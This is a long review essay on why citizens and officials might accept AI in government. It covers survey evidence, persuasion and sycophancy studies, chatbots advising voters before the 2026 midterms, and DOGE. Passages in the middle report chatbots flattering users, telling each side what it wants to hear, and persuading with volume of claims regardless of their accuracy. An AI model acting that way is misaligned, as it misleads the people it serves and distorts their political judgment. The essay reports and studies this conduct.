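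König's method could also understate the role of disappointment. Suppose years of bad government lead a woman to stop caring about open debate, and she would now accept an AI for that reason. If a regression compares her with people who care equally little about debate, her support will appear to be an effect of her view of democracy, even though disappointment caused that view. To detect this, researchers would need to follow the same people over several years, or change how they feel about politicians in an experiment and see whether their view of AI changes too.

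People's views of AI might also shape their views of politics. König thinks this is unlikely, because people form their basic political attitudes over a lifetime and have only recently had reason to think about AI in government. That is reasonable, but later experiments by Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs on the belief that AI will take people's jobs make it less certain. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy*, a press release about their 2026 paper, reports that expectations and fears about AI were enough to change people's attitudes to democracy. If so, some people may be unhappy with democracy partly because of what they expect from AI.

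König goes further than his data when he says that citizens are very unlikely to call for AI as a rescuer if politics gets worse. He compared satisfied and dissatisfied Germans at one point in time, in a fairly stable country, so he can't rule out that people in a political crisis would react differently.

### Singapore, Greece and the least democratic countries

Comparing countries is another way to test the theory, since trust differs far more between Greece and Singapore than between most Germans. For *AI Suffrage*, published in 2022, Suter, Meckel and colleagues surveyed 6,043 people in Greece, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States. They asked respondents to imagine that their government had introduced an AI system to vote in place of citizens. The system would gather digital data about each citizen to work out their political preferences, and the proposals that matched what most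 people wanted would become law.

| Country | Confidence in parliament | Would support the system | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 75.5% | 39% | 34% |
| Switzerland | 54.4% | 37% | 37% |
| United States | 14.8% | 37% | 45% |
| Greece | 14.2% | 25% | 50% |

This table does not suggest that disappointment leads people to AI. Greece had the least confidence in its parliament and was the most opposed to letting an AI vote, while the country with the most confidence was the most willing. Greeks are not hostile to experts either. A study of nine European democracies that König cites put 19 per cent of Greeks in a strongly technocratic group, the highest share of any country, compared with 6.5 per cent of Germans.

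Four countries are too few to prove the opposite, that trust makes people accept AI. Americans had almost as little confidence in their legislature as Greeks did, yet their support for the system was 12 points higher. Respondents also joined through links in shopping, gaming and messaging apps and earned small rewards, so, like other online volunteers, they may not represent the wider population.

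Discontent also explained almost nothing within each country. Suter and colleagues asked whether people thought the political system was fair, were satisfied with it, had confidence in the government and found politicians competent. Apart from a barely detectable effect of satisfaction in Singapore, none of these answers predicted acceptance. Favoring rule by experts didn't predict it either, which matches König's result from Germany. But people who believed that the AI system would produce better policies had 1.6 to 2 times the odds of accepting it, depending on the country.

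The researchers compared people who expected equally good policies from the AI, which may have removed some of the effect of disappointment they were looking for. The questionnaire defined better policies as better than those the usual political process produces, and a low opinion of politicians is one reason to expect an AI to do better.

*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025), a Hungarian working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, compared survey answers from 48,340 adults in 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores each country from 0 to 10. People in less democratic countries tended to accept AI more. For each five-point rise in the democracy score, acceptance was about 0.7 points lower on the survey's rating scale, or about 0.2 points lower after adjusting for age, education, national income and familiarity with AI.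 The pattern held when the researchers used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, and when they excluded China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt.

This result would support the common explanation if people with worse governments were more disappointed with them, but the index measures institutions, not how citizens feel about them. People in less democratic countries can be content with their rulers, or at least say they are, as in Singapore. Kiss and Rosa-García cite a 2025 study of eight European countries by Pham and colleagues, in which people in flawed democracies trusted government bodies more than people in full democracies did and had a more positive attitude to AI. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest explanations that don't involve anger. For example, people who rarely get reasons for official decisions may stop expecting them, and so mind less when a computer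 gives none.

The paper's survey also asked about AI in general, including whether its output is accurate and whether people would share information with it. The paper is therefore only indirect evidence about government by AI, but it weakens the argument that healthy scepticism about AI comes from bad experience of the state.

### Who would run the AI?

Distrust might make people both more eager to replace politicians and more suspicious of any AI the government offers them. In the voting study, the Greek government would have introduced the AI and collected people's data, so a Greek who thought the government was dishonest had a good reason to refuse the AI as well as a reason to want politicians replaced. The share of Greeks who trust their national government fell from 32 per cent in 2023 to 24 per cent in 2025, according to the Greek news site ot.gr (2026), which could strengthen both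 reactions.

Surveys from Britain and Japan fit this idea fairly well. For *Democracy by algorithm?* (2025), Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara asked online panels in both countries questions much like König's in November 2024. They analysed answers from 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan. On a five-point scale, support for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" averaged 1.40 in Britain, where nearly four in five people rejected it outright, and 2.21 in Japan. The same team's *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026) covers the questions about administrative work.

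The two papers together show how support for each use of AI varies with trust in government. The figures below show how many points higher support was, on the five-point scale, for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale. They compare people of similar age, sex, education and political leaning.

| Use of AI | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Routine administrative tasks | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Complex administrative tasks | 0.10 | 0.09 |
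| Helping members of parliament decide | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Taking decisions for politicians | 0.02 (no detectable link) | 0.05 |

None of these numbers is negative, as they would be if distrust led people to AI. The links are small, and smaller still after adjusting for people's general feelings about AI. In both countries, trust matters least when AI would make decisions instead of politicians. This may be because people who distrust the government don't want it to have powerful new tools, which lowers their support for every use of AI in the table, but are also happier than others to see politicians lose power, which raises their support only in the last row. In Britain the two effects might cancel out, and in Germany the second might be slightly stronger.

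This is a guess, and there is a simpler explanation for the British figure. When four people in five give the lowest possible answer, little variation is left for trust or anything else to explain. A better test would describe the same AI to everyone but tell some people that the government would run it and others that an independent body would. If distrustful people objected only to the government-run version, disappointment would be a stronger motive than these surveys suggest.

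The OECD has much more data on government-run AI. Its 2025 survey asked how confident people were that government agencies using AI would do six things, such as lower costs, treat people fairly and protect personal data. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that 35 per cent were not confident about any of the six, while 22 per cent were confident about five or all six. More people thought AI would bring services better suited to their needs (43 per cent) than thought it would treat everyone fairly (35 per cent).

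People who trusted their government were more positive about its use of AI. But positive views were most strongly linked to the belief that the government would regulate new technology properly. People who held this belief were confident about 0.75 more of the six outcomes, on average, than similar people who didn't. Telling people that an AI is capable will presumably not persuade those who doubt that officials can control it.

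This relationship did not hold between countries. Norway and Iceland are two of only eight OECD countries in the survey where most people trust the national government, yet more than 40 per cent of people in each had low confidence in its use of AI. Latvia and Slovakia were just as sceptical. Switzerland and South Korea, also among the eight, were unusually positive. So the contrast between trusting Singapore and distrustful Greece would probably be much less clear if the table included thirty more countries.

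### Government without the arguments

A wish to be left alone may explain the preference better than anger does. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that many Americans have little desire to take part in politics. They dislike the arguing and bargaining, and want capable, unselfish people to run the country quietly. They want democracy to be there if they need it but otherwise out of sight, hence the title. Later researchers, cited by König, put between a quarter and a third of Finns in this group, and more than a third of people in Spain and the United Kingdom.

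An AI seems to suit stealth democrats because it doesn't engage in partisan arguments and has no career to advance. The system that Suter and colleagues described is close to their ideal, because it would find out what people want and act on it without asking them to do anything. The people who accepted the system also resembled stealth democrats. In Greece, Singapore and the United States, those who attached less importance to voting were more likely to accept it. So were people in Singapore, Switzerland and the United States who felt unsure of their ability to judge political questions. These effects were modest, but they were more consistent than those of any kind of discontent.

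König's results suggest the same. He didn't use the usual questions about stealth democracy because they mix the wish for quiet government with complaints about politicians. His post-democratic view comes close to that wish without the complaints, and people who held it were more willing to let AI replace politicians. Although they also think that politicians should be left to govern undisturbed, someone who is happy to leave decisions to professionals she never hears from may not much mind whether the professional is a person. The majoritarian-relativist view has a similar effect for a different reason. A resident who only wants the city's housing budget to match what most people would like has no particular need for councillors to debate it first.

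Indifference to how decisions are made therefore fits the evidence somewhat better than anger does, but it is still far from a full explanation. Stealth democrats are supposed to like leaving decisions to independent experts, yet neither survey found that this preference made people more favourable to AI. Even the voting system that seemed to suit stealth democrats had more supporters than opponents only in Singapore. And in the Collective Intelligence Project's 2026 survey, half the participants chose an AI that would help them decide for themselves, which suggests that they want some part in politics, although people may tell a pollster they would take part and then not do so.

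Some people who seem indifferent may have given up. The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) reports that only 31 per cent of people believe the political system gives people like them a say in what government does, and that those who believe it are much more likely to trust the government. Someone who stays out of politics because nobody listens can look similar in a survey to someone who finds it boring, but they would want different things from an AI. The first might welcome a system that passed her views on to the council but would probably object to losing her vote, while the second might be glad to lose it. Researchers could tell them apart by asking people to choose between an AI that decides and a citizens' assembly with real power, in which they might have to serve.

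## Why does a machine's judgment seem fairer or wiser than a person's?

In the four-country study of AI voting by Suter and colleagues, complaints about politics hardly predicted who would accept the system, but the belief that it would produce better policies did. Some reasons for this belief are much better than others. A low error rate is a good reason to trust a machine's next decision, as long as the rate stays low. A quick, well-organised answer is a weaker reason, because it is just as impressive when it is wrong.

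### A judge with nothing to gain

A machine has no career to protect and no relatives to favor, so people tend to assume it will treat everyone alike. This should appeal most to those who expect officials to treat them badly. Miller and Keiser (2021) tested this idea in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making* by asking people to choose between police officers and a red-light camera.

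Université Laval's *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, a research summary, describes an experiment with 394 people recruited online, 116 of them Black and 278 white. They all read the same invented news story about a local government that could either post an officer at a troublesome road junction or install a camera there. The accompanying photograph showed two Black officers in one version and two white officers in the other. Among Black respondents, 43 per cent preferred the camera when the officers were Black and 59 per cent when they were white. The photograph made no significant difference to white respondents.

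This preference is sensible for a driver who expects white officers to treat her unfairly, because the camera applies one rule to every car and can't search anyone. Among Black respondents who saw white officers, 36 per cent named the likelihood of a search as one of the two things that mattered most for fairness, compared with 16 per cent of those who saw Black officers. But a camera removes both the officer's judgment and the encounter with the police, so the experiment can't show which one people wanted to avoid. The groups were also small, probably around 60 Black respondents for each photograph.

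A red-light camera checks one fact against a fixed rule, so it is much simpler than the AI systems that people now imagine in government. A machine can be unfair even if it has no personal interest in a decision. A system that learns from past decisions can reproduce the prejudices of the officials who made them, as Pickering and colleagues note in their review of earlier research. TechRadar's *'They are not human'* describes a Hebrew University study that compared about a thousand people with AI models in over 43,000 simulated decisions, such as how much to lend a small business owner or whether to trust a babysitter. Like the human participants, the models favoured people who seemed competent and honest, but they also had systematic biases of their own.

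The belief that a machine has no motives also changes how people respond to bad treatment. In an experiment at University College Dublin's business school, participants could accept 10 cents of a dollar while their partner got 90, or refuse and leave both with nothing. BlueSky Education's *People act more rationally when interacting with AI, new research finds* reports that participants were significantly more likely to accept when they believed the partner was an AI. The researchers speculate that people expect fairness and reciprocity from each other but not from a machine. They add that participants may simply have been adjusting to a partner they considered highly logical.

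The ten cents were worth the same either way, and the split was equally lopsided. If people react to government similarly, tenants might put up with a cut in rent support if software made it, but fight the same cut if a minister did. A government could then mistake the lack of protest for a sign that the software was fairer.

### Compared with whom?

People rarely judge a machine without comparing it to a person, and the comparison can make the machine look better. Florian Stoeckel of the University of Exeter and three colleagues asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job. Everyone answered once about AI systems and once about human recruiters, in random order. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that people who considered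 AI first were more worried about human recruiters, while people who considered human recruiters first were less worried about AI.

It is reasonable to compare AI with human recruiters, since an applicant who has to face one or the other should want to know which discriminates less. A biased AI could still be the better choice if the recruiters are worse. But participants changed their assessment because the order of two questions had put a different alternative in their minds. The order doesn't affect how often AI or recruiters discriminate, and participants had learned nothing new about either. In University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, Stoeckel says AI can look better once people make the comparison, "not just worse".

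The Exeter result is also a reason to be careful with polls. Rasmussen Reports reminded young Americans that many people are unhappy with officials before asking them about handing power to an AI. The result suggests that such a reminder would make the AI look safer as well as making the officials look worse. The size of the effect is hard to judge because the university's press releases don't report it. The comparison may also be uneven, since most people know of some official's failures but few have lived under a government AI.

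### Tasks that seem to have a right answer

People accept a machine more readily when they see a task as technical. Pickering and colleagues found that people in Britain and Japan were fairly open to AI for routine administration but less so for complex or discretionary decisions. This is sensible. When a question has a correct answer that somebody can later check, accuracy matters most, and a machine that calculates well has an obvious advantage, but better calculation won't settle a disagreement about what to value.

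Many government decisions, like setting the housing budget, involve both technical and non-technical questions, but a computer program may present its recommendation as a single score. Someone who sees only the score could easily mistake the whole decision for a technical one and defer to the machine on all of it.

People may also be imagining a machine unlike current AI. Pickering and colleagues cite research in which people found systems with explicit, pre-programmed rules more transparent and fairer than systems that learn from data. A clerk can explain a parking permit rule to an applicant, but often nobody can fully explain why a learning system reached a particular result. If people accept AI for technical work because they imagine a machine that follows fixed rules, some of that acceptance will not carry over to current AI.

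### What people will trade for accuracy

Surveys often ask whether a human should stay involved in a decision, but not what people would give up for it. In December 2019, for *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (2023), Horvath, James and colleagues showed 2,143 people in the United Kingdom pairs of systems for processing permits and asked which one they preferred. The systems differed in accuracy, cost, human involvement, the right to appeal and other features. The researchers varied each feature at random so they could estimate how much it changed the chance that someone would choose a system.

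All participants judged systems for work visas. Half also judged systems for parking permits that depended on where people lived, which left officials little discretion. The other half judged systems for permits that depended on need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a lot of discretion. The figures below are changes in percentage points.

| Change to the system | Work visas | Parking, by location | Parking, by need |
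|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the algorithm's decisions are correct, up from 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| 90% are correct, up from 80% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| An application costs £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Nobody can appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| The official makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

Accuracy and cost mattered far more to respondents than human involvement. A larger human role also did little to make up for a system's other faults, although Horvath and colleagues had expected it to. Respondents seem to have cared mainly about getting a correct decision at a low cost. Accuracy is also the best reason for trusting a machine, because it ties that trust directly to whether the machine is right.

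But the respondents did not want to leave everything to an accurate machine. Losing the right to appeal deterred them slightly more than halving the error rate, from 20 to 10 per cent, attracted them. They cared more about being able to get a wrong decision changed than about whether a person shared in making it. The right to appeal may therefore matter more to public acceptance of algorithmic government than the "human in the loop" that officials often promise.

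For need-based parking permits, Horvath and colleagues report that respondents preferred to limit the official's share of the decision to 25 per cent. This is surprising, because one would expect people to want more human judgment where officials have to weigh up an applicant's circumstances. Perhaps respondents feared that an official with the discretion to be kind to a carer with an unusual case could also do favours for friends. The evidence for this preference is thin, though. The effect was only 4 points and met a looser statistical standard than researchers usually require, and the results for larger human shares were close to zero.

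The experiment has two limits that matter for politics. Every option used some AI, so respondents could not choose to do without it. They also learned each algorithm's accuracy from the description and had no reason to doubt it. Citizens rarely have a trustworthy accuracy figure, and even a correct average can hide frequent mistakes in unusual cases. For many political decisions no such figure could exist, because people disagree about which decision would have been correct.

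### Fluent, quick and full of facts

Without a trustworthy accuracy figure, people judge an answer by how it sounds. The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked participants to watch humans or AI systems make decisions and estimate how confident each one was. According to HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, participants took speed and apparent ease as signs of confidence, even when this was unjustified. A person's speed can be informative because someone who knows an answer well usually gives it quickly, but a chatbot produces a false answer about as fast as a true one.

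Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, thinks that chatbots also change how people feel about their own minds. In Digi24's *Utilizatorii serviciilor de inteligență artificială*, she says that chatbots seem to listen closely and break information into pieces that are easy to take in, so users feel that they understand. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. Heyes is explaining survey answers, not reporting an experiment, but her account would help explain why a chatbot can seem wiser than a politician. A politician at a public meeting has two minutes for each question and may not answer it, while a chatbot will explain pension policy for as long as anyone keeps asking.

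People may also be less willing to admit that they don't know something when an answer is always available. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* describes experiments by Valerio Capraro and colleagues that have not yet been peer reviewed. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer. In the first experiment, people working alone declined 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for those who could ask an AI. Across the experiments, people working alone were right 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 9.2 per cent for those with the AI.

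The researchers deliberately picked questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so these figures don't show that AI advice usually makes people less accurate. Following it might well have helped with ordinary questions. But the study does show that people became more certain even though the advice was bad, which is a problem in politics, where nobody may know whether a reform will work.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence on how convincing chatbots can be. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI trying to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Compared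 with a non-political chat, a conversation with a debater moved opinions by 8.3 points, and a conversation with an AI moved them 4.6 points more than that.

Most of this advantage seems to have come from how much the AI wrote. In the first experiment, the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. It also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

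The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought that partner had lied, and participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, but how well informed an adviser seemed to participants was no guide to its accuracy.

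In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the AI with professional canvassers at asking people to donate to Save the Children out of a £1 bonus. Participants rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to. The AI raised about 21 pence more per person than a neutral chat did, and the canvassers about 7 pence more.

These effects mostly faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. One conversation therefore changes little in the long run, although people who consult a chatbot every day might renew the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions about policies and gifts to charity. They did not ask whether people who had found the AI convincing would take the much bigger step of letting it govern.

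Chatbots are also often sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. A common explanation is that developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, warns in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that a chatbot may select points that support the way a voter already leans, so that she becomes more confident "without necessarily learning more about the world". David Rand of Cornell University recommends giving the chatbot a standing instruction to provide accurate answers instead of welcome ones, according to Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026).

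Batista and Rand were advising voters, not reporting measurements of how far flattery changes political views. But if they are right, sycophancy could make a chatbot seem impartial to people who disagree with each other. It could tell two neighbours with opposite views on immigration what each wants to hear, in separate conversations, and both might find it balanced and sensible. A politician who did this would soon have to explain the contradiction.

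### Disliking the adviser but taking the advice

Most people in surveys don't want machines in charge, which is puzzling if machines seem so fair and wise. Two older experiments seemed to give opposite results. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to advice about numerical estimates when they thought it came from an algorithm.

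These findings are compatible, because people in the first study had seen the algorithm make mistakes, whereas people in the second generally took its advice without learning how good it was. Both studies predate today's chatbots, and later experiments suggest that aversion to algorithms is less fixed than it seemed. The Conversation's *As the status quo shifts, we're becoming more forgiving* describes one in which researchers told participants whether humans or algorithms traditionally did a task, then asked them to judge the same mistake made by a human or an algorithm. Participants were harsher on whichever one didn't traditionally do the task.

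Part of algorithm aversion may therefore be suspicion of anything new, which would weaken as software takes on more public work. Citizens might then stop rejecting useful systems over a single error, but they might also excuse a harmful error because the software has always done the job.

People's stated preferences can also differ from how they use advice. Researchers at City St George's, University of London, asked over 1,250 people whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or an AI. Participants then made investment decisions with real money, received advice from one or the other at random, and could change their minds. Most preferred a human adviser, yet the AI's advice influenced them just as much (Ракурс, *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*). Officials can defer too readily to advice from either source. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021),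 in *Human-AI Interactions*, found no significant difference between how far people followed algorithms and human experts.

The investment result suggests that surveys could understate how readily people defer to AI, though people may be more careful with their votes than with their savings. Someone who tells a pollster that no AI should make political decisions may still follow one when it gives a clear answer to a question they have no time to research.

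### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Before the midterm elections of November 2026, some American voters used chatbots to help them decide how to vote. NPR reported that Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, which compared the candidates against principles he had explained to it. Lisa Veldran, a retired city council employee in Wisconsin, asked Google's Gemini for a table comparing two candidates for governor. Tyler Black, a software executive in Nashville, used chatbots only for local races, which few newspapers still cover.

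The last of these reasons is practical and has little to do with faith in machines. If the local paper has closed and a ballot lists a dozen unfamiliar names, a voter may have to ask a chatbot or guess. None of these three people handed over the decision entirely. Veldran used the table as research, Black often checked one chatbot's answers against another's, and Johnson knew that ChatGPT was "kind of a people pleaser". Batista doubts that knowing this is enough to protect anyone. He also hasn't seen evidence that comparing chatbots works, although he thinks it is better than asking the same one twice.

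AI chatbots sometimes give wrong answers about elections, in ways that voters would struggle to notice. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports tests of seven popular AI services by Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit that studies democracy. In October, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline. Across all election questions, 5.1 per cent of answers had a clear factual error.

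The error rate depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information on how to vote about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic objected that the researchers had run some tests through a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers replied that they had compared the interface with the ordinary website and found similar results. Whether voters were worse off also depends on how often friends and campaign leaflets get a deadline wrong.

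Some failures would not count as errors. When a Marketplace journalist asked Claude about a campaign finance measure on the California ballot, Claude gave useful details but summed up the measure as giving candidates more funding choices. The journalist, who had covered the subject for years, thought it was really about the influence of big money. Both descriptions may be accurate, but a voter who reads only one has received part of a political argument.

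Reporters at NPR also tested whether chatbots would tell people whom to vote for. They posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York and gave the same requests to five chatbots. All five declined at first. When the liberal voter claimed to be in a hurry and asked for a quick list of the most left-leaning candidates, Claude named one for each race. ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI also gave lists to both the liberal and the conservative, and only Gemini did not. The lists followed preferences the reporters had stated, so the chatbots were not promoting a party. But a voter who copied such a list onto her ballot would be relying on the machine to judge which candidates best matched her views, and perhaps whether anything else about the candidates mattered.

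She might trust the list because a chatbot is not running for office. Candidates know this too. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a policy institute, told NPR that campaigns have begun to write online material for chatbots to find and repeat. He said an answer about a candidate may just reflect "who worked hardest to get into it".

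## Why do officials hand decisions to algorithms?

An official who adopts an algorithm changes how the state treats other people, whereas a voter who asks a chatbot about her ballot wants help with her own choice. The official may not think the algorithm is especially fair or wise. She may adopt it because she has too many files, because a minister wants quick results, or because a newspaper has accused her office of favouring its friends. An agency can also buy software without asking whether citizens want it, so government can become more algorithmic even where most people tell pollsters they would rather it didn't.

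### Too many cases and too little money

About 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting for a decision on disability benefits, according to *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025), an essay in favour of public bodies using AI. It proposes using software for a first review of the documents in each claim. A human decision may come too late for these claimants, which is a good argument for using software. But faster decisions only help if they are right. Claimants whom the software wrongly refuses will appeal, so shortening the wait for a first decision could lengthen the wait for an appeal.

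In Britain, cabinet ministers hoped AI would save money. *The silent coup*, Dunn's (2026) investigation for the New Statesman, describes a meeting in November 2024, when Keir Starmer's ministers were new to office and facing budget cuts. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told them that language models could take over administrative work from civil servants and make the state faster and more productive. Simon Case, then head of the civil service, remembers the presentations making ministers think, "This is the way out of this problem."

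The promised savings were attractive. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, claimed that AI could save the government £37 billion a year. The next year Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, spoke of a "£45bn jackpot", which Dunn calculates would cut government borrowing by a third. Both figures were forecasts, and the institute gets most of its money from the foundation of Larry Ellison, an American software billionaire. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who advised Starmer, had already warned that AI could not simply fill gaps in government. He thought the only way to find out whether the savings existed was to dismantle parts of the state and rebuild them.

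The government used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in the spending review of June 2025, and officials told Dunn that an act of parliament contains text from a language model. These examples support a more modest claim than his conclusion that AI is already writing British laws and that officials are quietly handing over control. The AI gave advice and drafted text, which are the two lowest levels of delegation, and ministers and parliament still had to approve the results. But how much control they kept depends on how closely they checked those results, and members of parliament could hardly take special care over the AI's text if nobody had told them it was there.

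AI can also help an official's career. The spending review set aside £2 billion for AI while requiring departments to make cuts elsewhere, so officials who backed AI were backing an area that was growing. One adviser told Dunn that AI's advocates were "a higher calibre of official". Most of his sources asked for anonymity, which makes such remarks hard to check, but civil servants probably paid attention to where the money was going.

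### The same rule in every office

Two benefit offices may disagree about what proves an address. If one accepts a letter from a landlord and the other insists on an electricity bill, people in identical circumstances get different answers. A manager can issue guidance and train her staff, but software that applies one test in both offices will probably make their decisions consistent sooner. This is fairer, but a clerk who would have accepted a letter from a women's refuge can't do so if the form has no box for it.

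Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, argued in 2002 that computerisation moves discretion from the officials who meet citizens to the people who design the systems. For example, clerks used to decide case by case which documents to accept, but now whoever designs the form decides once for everybody.

Leaders may hand decisions to algorithms to gain more control over their staff. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) describes a view of bureaucracy found among people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans at almost any intellectual task. They think bureaucracy distorts a leader's orders on the way down, and that AI agents would solve this by doing exactly what the leader wants. The paper quotes Dean Ball, who wrote in March 2025 that managers would soon say "jump" and that as many as millions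 of agents would answer "how high?". Ball noted that this technology was arriving just as Republicans were arguing for a president with undivided control of the executive branch. Soon afterwards he became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI plan.

Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials do much more than pass on orders. Leaders often give an agency several goals without ranking them, and its staff have to work out the balance. During the Depression, one American relief agency had to choose between spending to revive the economy and spending to help the unemployed immediately. König's point that somebody has to choose the aim before software can pursue it therefore applies to civil servants as well as elected politicians.

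AI might not give leaders the control they want. Farrell and Shalizi describe how Chinese leaders who could not see what local officials were doing judged them by figures such as economic growth, which the officials learned to manipulate. If leaders ask a language model to assess their subordinates, the subordinates can have their staff write flattering documents for it to read.

### DOGE and the expectation of AGI

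The best-known attempt to combine AI with political control of the civil service is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the programme of cuts that Elon Musk led for President Trump in 2025. In *What's the point of DOGE?*, Feeney (2025) found that both supporters and opponents were unsure whether it was meant to balance the budget, free businesses from regulation, make government more efficient or attack the president's enemies.

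Farrell and Shalizi think that expectations of AGI helped to inspire DOGE. They reason that someone who believes an agency exists only to carry out the leader's programme, and that software will soon be able to do that, would see little harm in dismissing thousands of experts. In *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, Farrell recalls asking someone close to DOGE, before it properly began, whether such cuts would damage the government's ability to act. The reply was roughly "so what?", because AGI would arrive by late 2026. Farrell and Shalizi say that DOGE also gave open-ended tasks to language models and AI agents, often with very bad results.

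One conversation with an outsider is weak evidence of why an administration acted, and Farrell and Shalizi say that the cuts had many overlapping causes. In a later post, *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell writes that he would be startled to learn that Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, had been reading the online manifestos behind these ideas. Small-government conservatives wanted to shrink the civil service long before anyone expected AGI. The evidence better supports the claim that the expectation of AGI made the cuts easier to justify, especially to people who might otherwise have worried about losing civil servants' expertise.

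DOGE's defenders see the same expectation as a reason to act. In a January 2025 essay, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation argued that software may "eventually eat the state". He pointed out that Uber and Lyft had displaced the commissions that regulated taxis, and suggested that competing platforms might one day take over other public functions by using AI to track reputations and settle disputes. DOGE looked to him like this strategy finally producing results. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, he said that a technological change as large as AGI should by default bring similarly large institutional change. Someone who accepts this could answer Farrell and Shalizi that the present civil service will not survive anyway, so a government might as well start replacing it.

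Hammond may be right that institutions will change, but that doesn't settle what a government should cut first. If it dismisses its experts and the software arrives late or does their work badly, it has neither experts nor working software. Waiting until a system has proved itself means losing some savings, but that loss is smaller and easier to reverse. Hammond also accepts, in a 2025 paper with Justin Bullock and Séb Krier that Farrell and Shalizi discuss, that an AI-powered state could become harder to understand and leave people less free.

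*DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government* defends the technology but not the programme, arguing that a different administration could have used the same tools to translate public services into more languages or speed up benefit claims. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell distinguishes DOGE's supporters, who wanted officials to answer to the people at the top, from other reformers, who want to free officials from rigid instructions so that they can respond to the public. Either group could use a program that summarises case files, and both would describe the result as efficiency.

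### Numbers for officials whom nobody trusts

Officials sometimes bind themselves to a calculation even when no leader wants to control them. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials adopt strict quantitative rules when their own authority is weak. An engineer whom everyone trusts can simply say that a dam is worth building, but if critics suspect her of doing a senator a favour, she needs a procedure that seems to leave no room for her preferences.

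Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* follows the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and improves rivers and harbours, from the 1920s to about 1960. Early in the century, people usually accepted the Corps' figures on its authority, so it had little need for standard methods. Around 1940, utility companies and railways began disputing the figures, and rival agencies such as the Bureau of Reclamation, which also built dams, produced calculations that favoured their own projects. The agencies failed to negotiate common rules, so they turned to economic theory for principles that none of them could dismiss as a rival's invention.

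The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* compares these American engineers with their counterparts in France and Britain, whom politicians and other agencies found harder to challenge. The Americans had to explain a project when anyone questioned it, and they used numbers as evidence of fairness. Porter's later article, *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem* (2007), stresses that engineers were using cost-benefit analysis before economists took it up. The method came more from agencies' need to defend themselves than from academic research.

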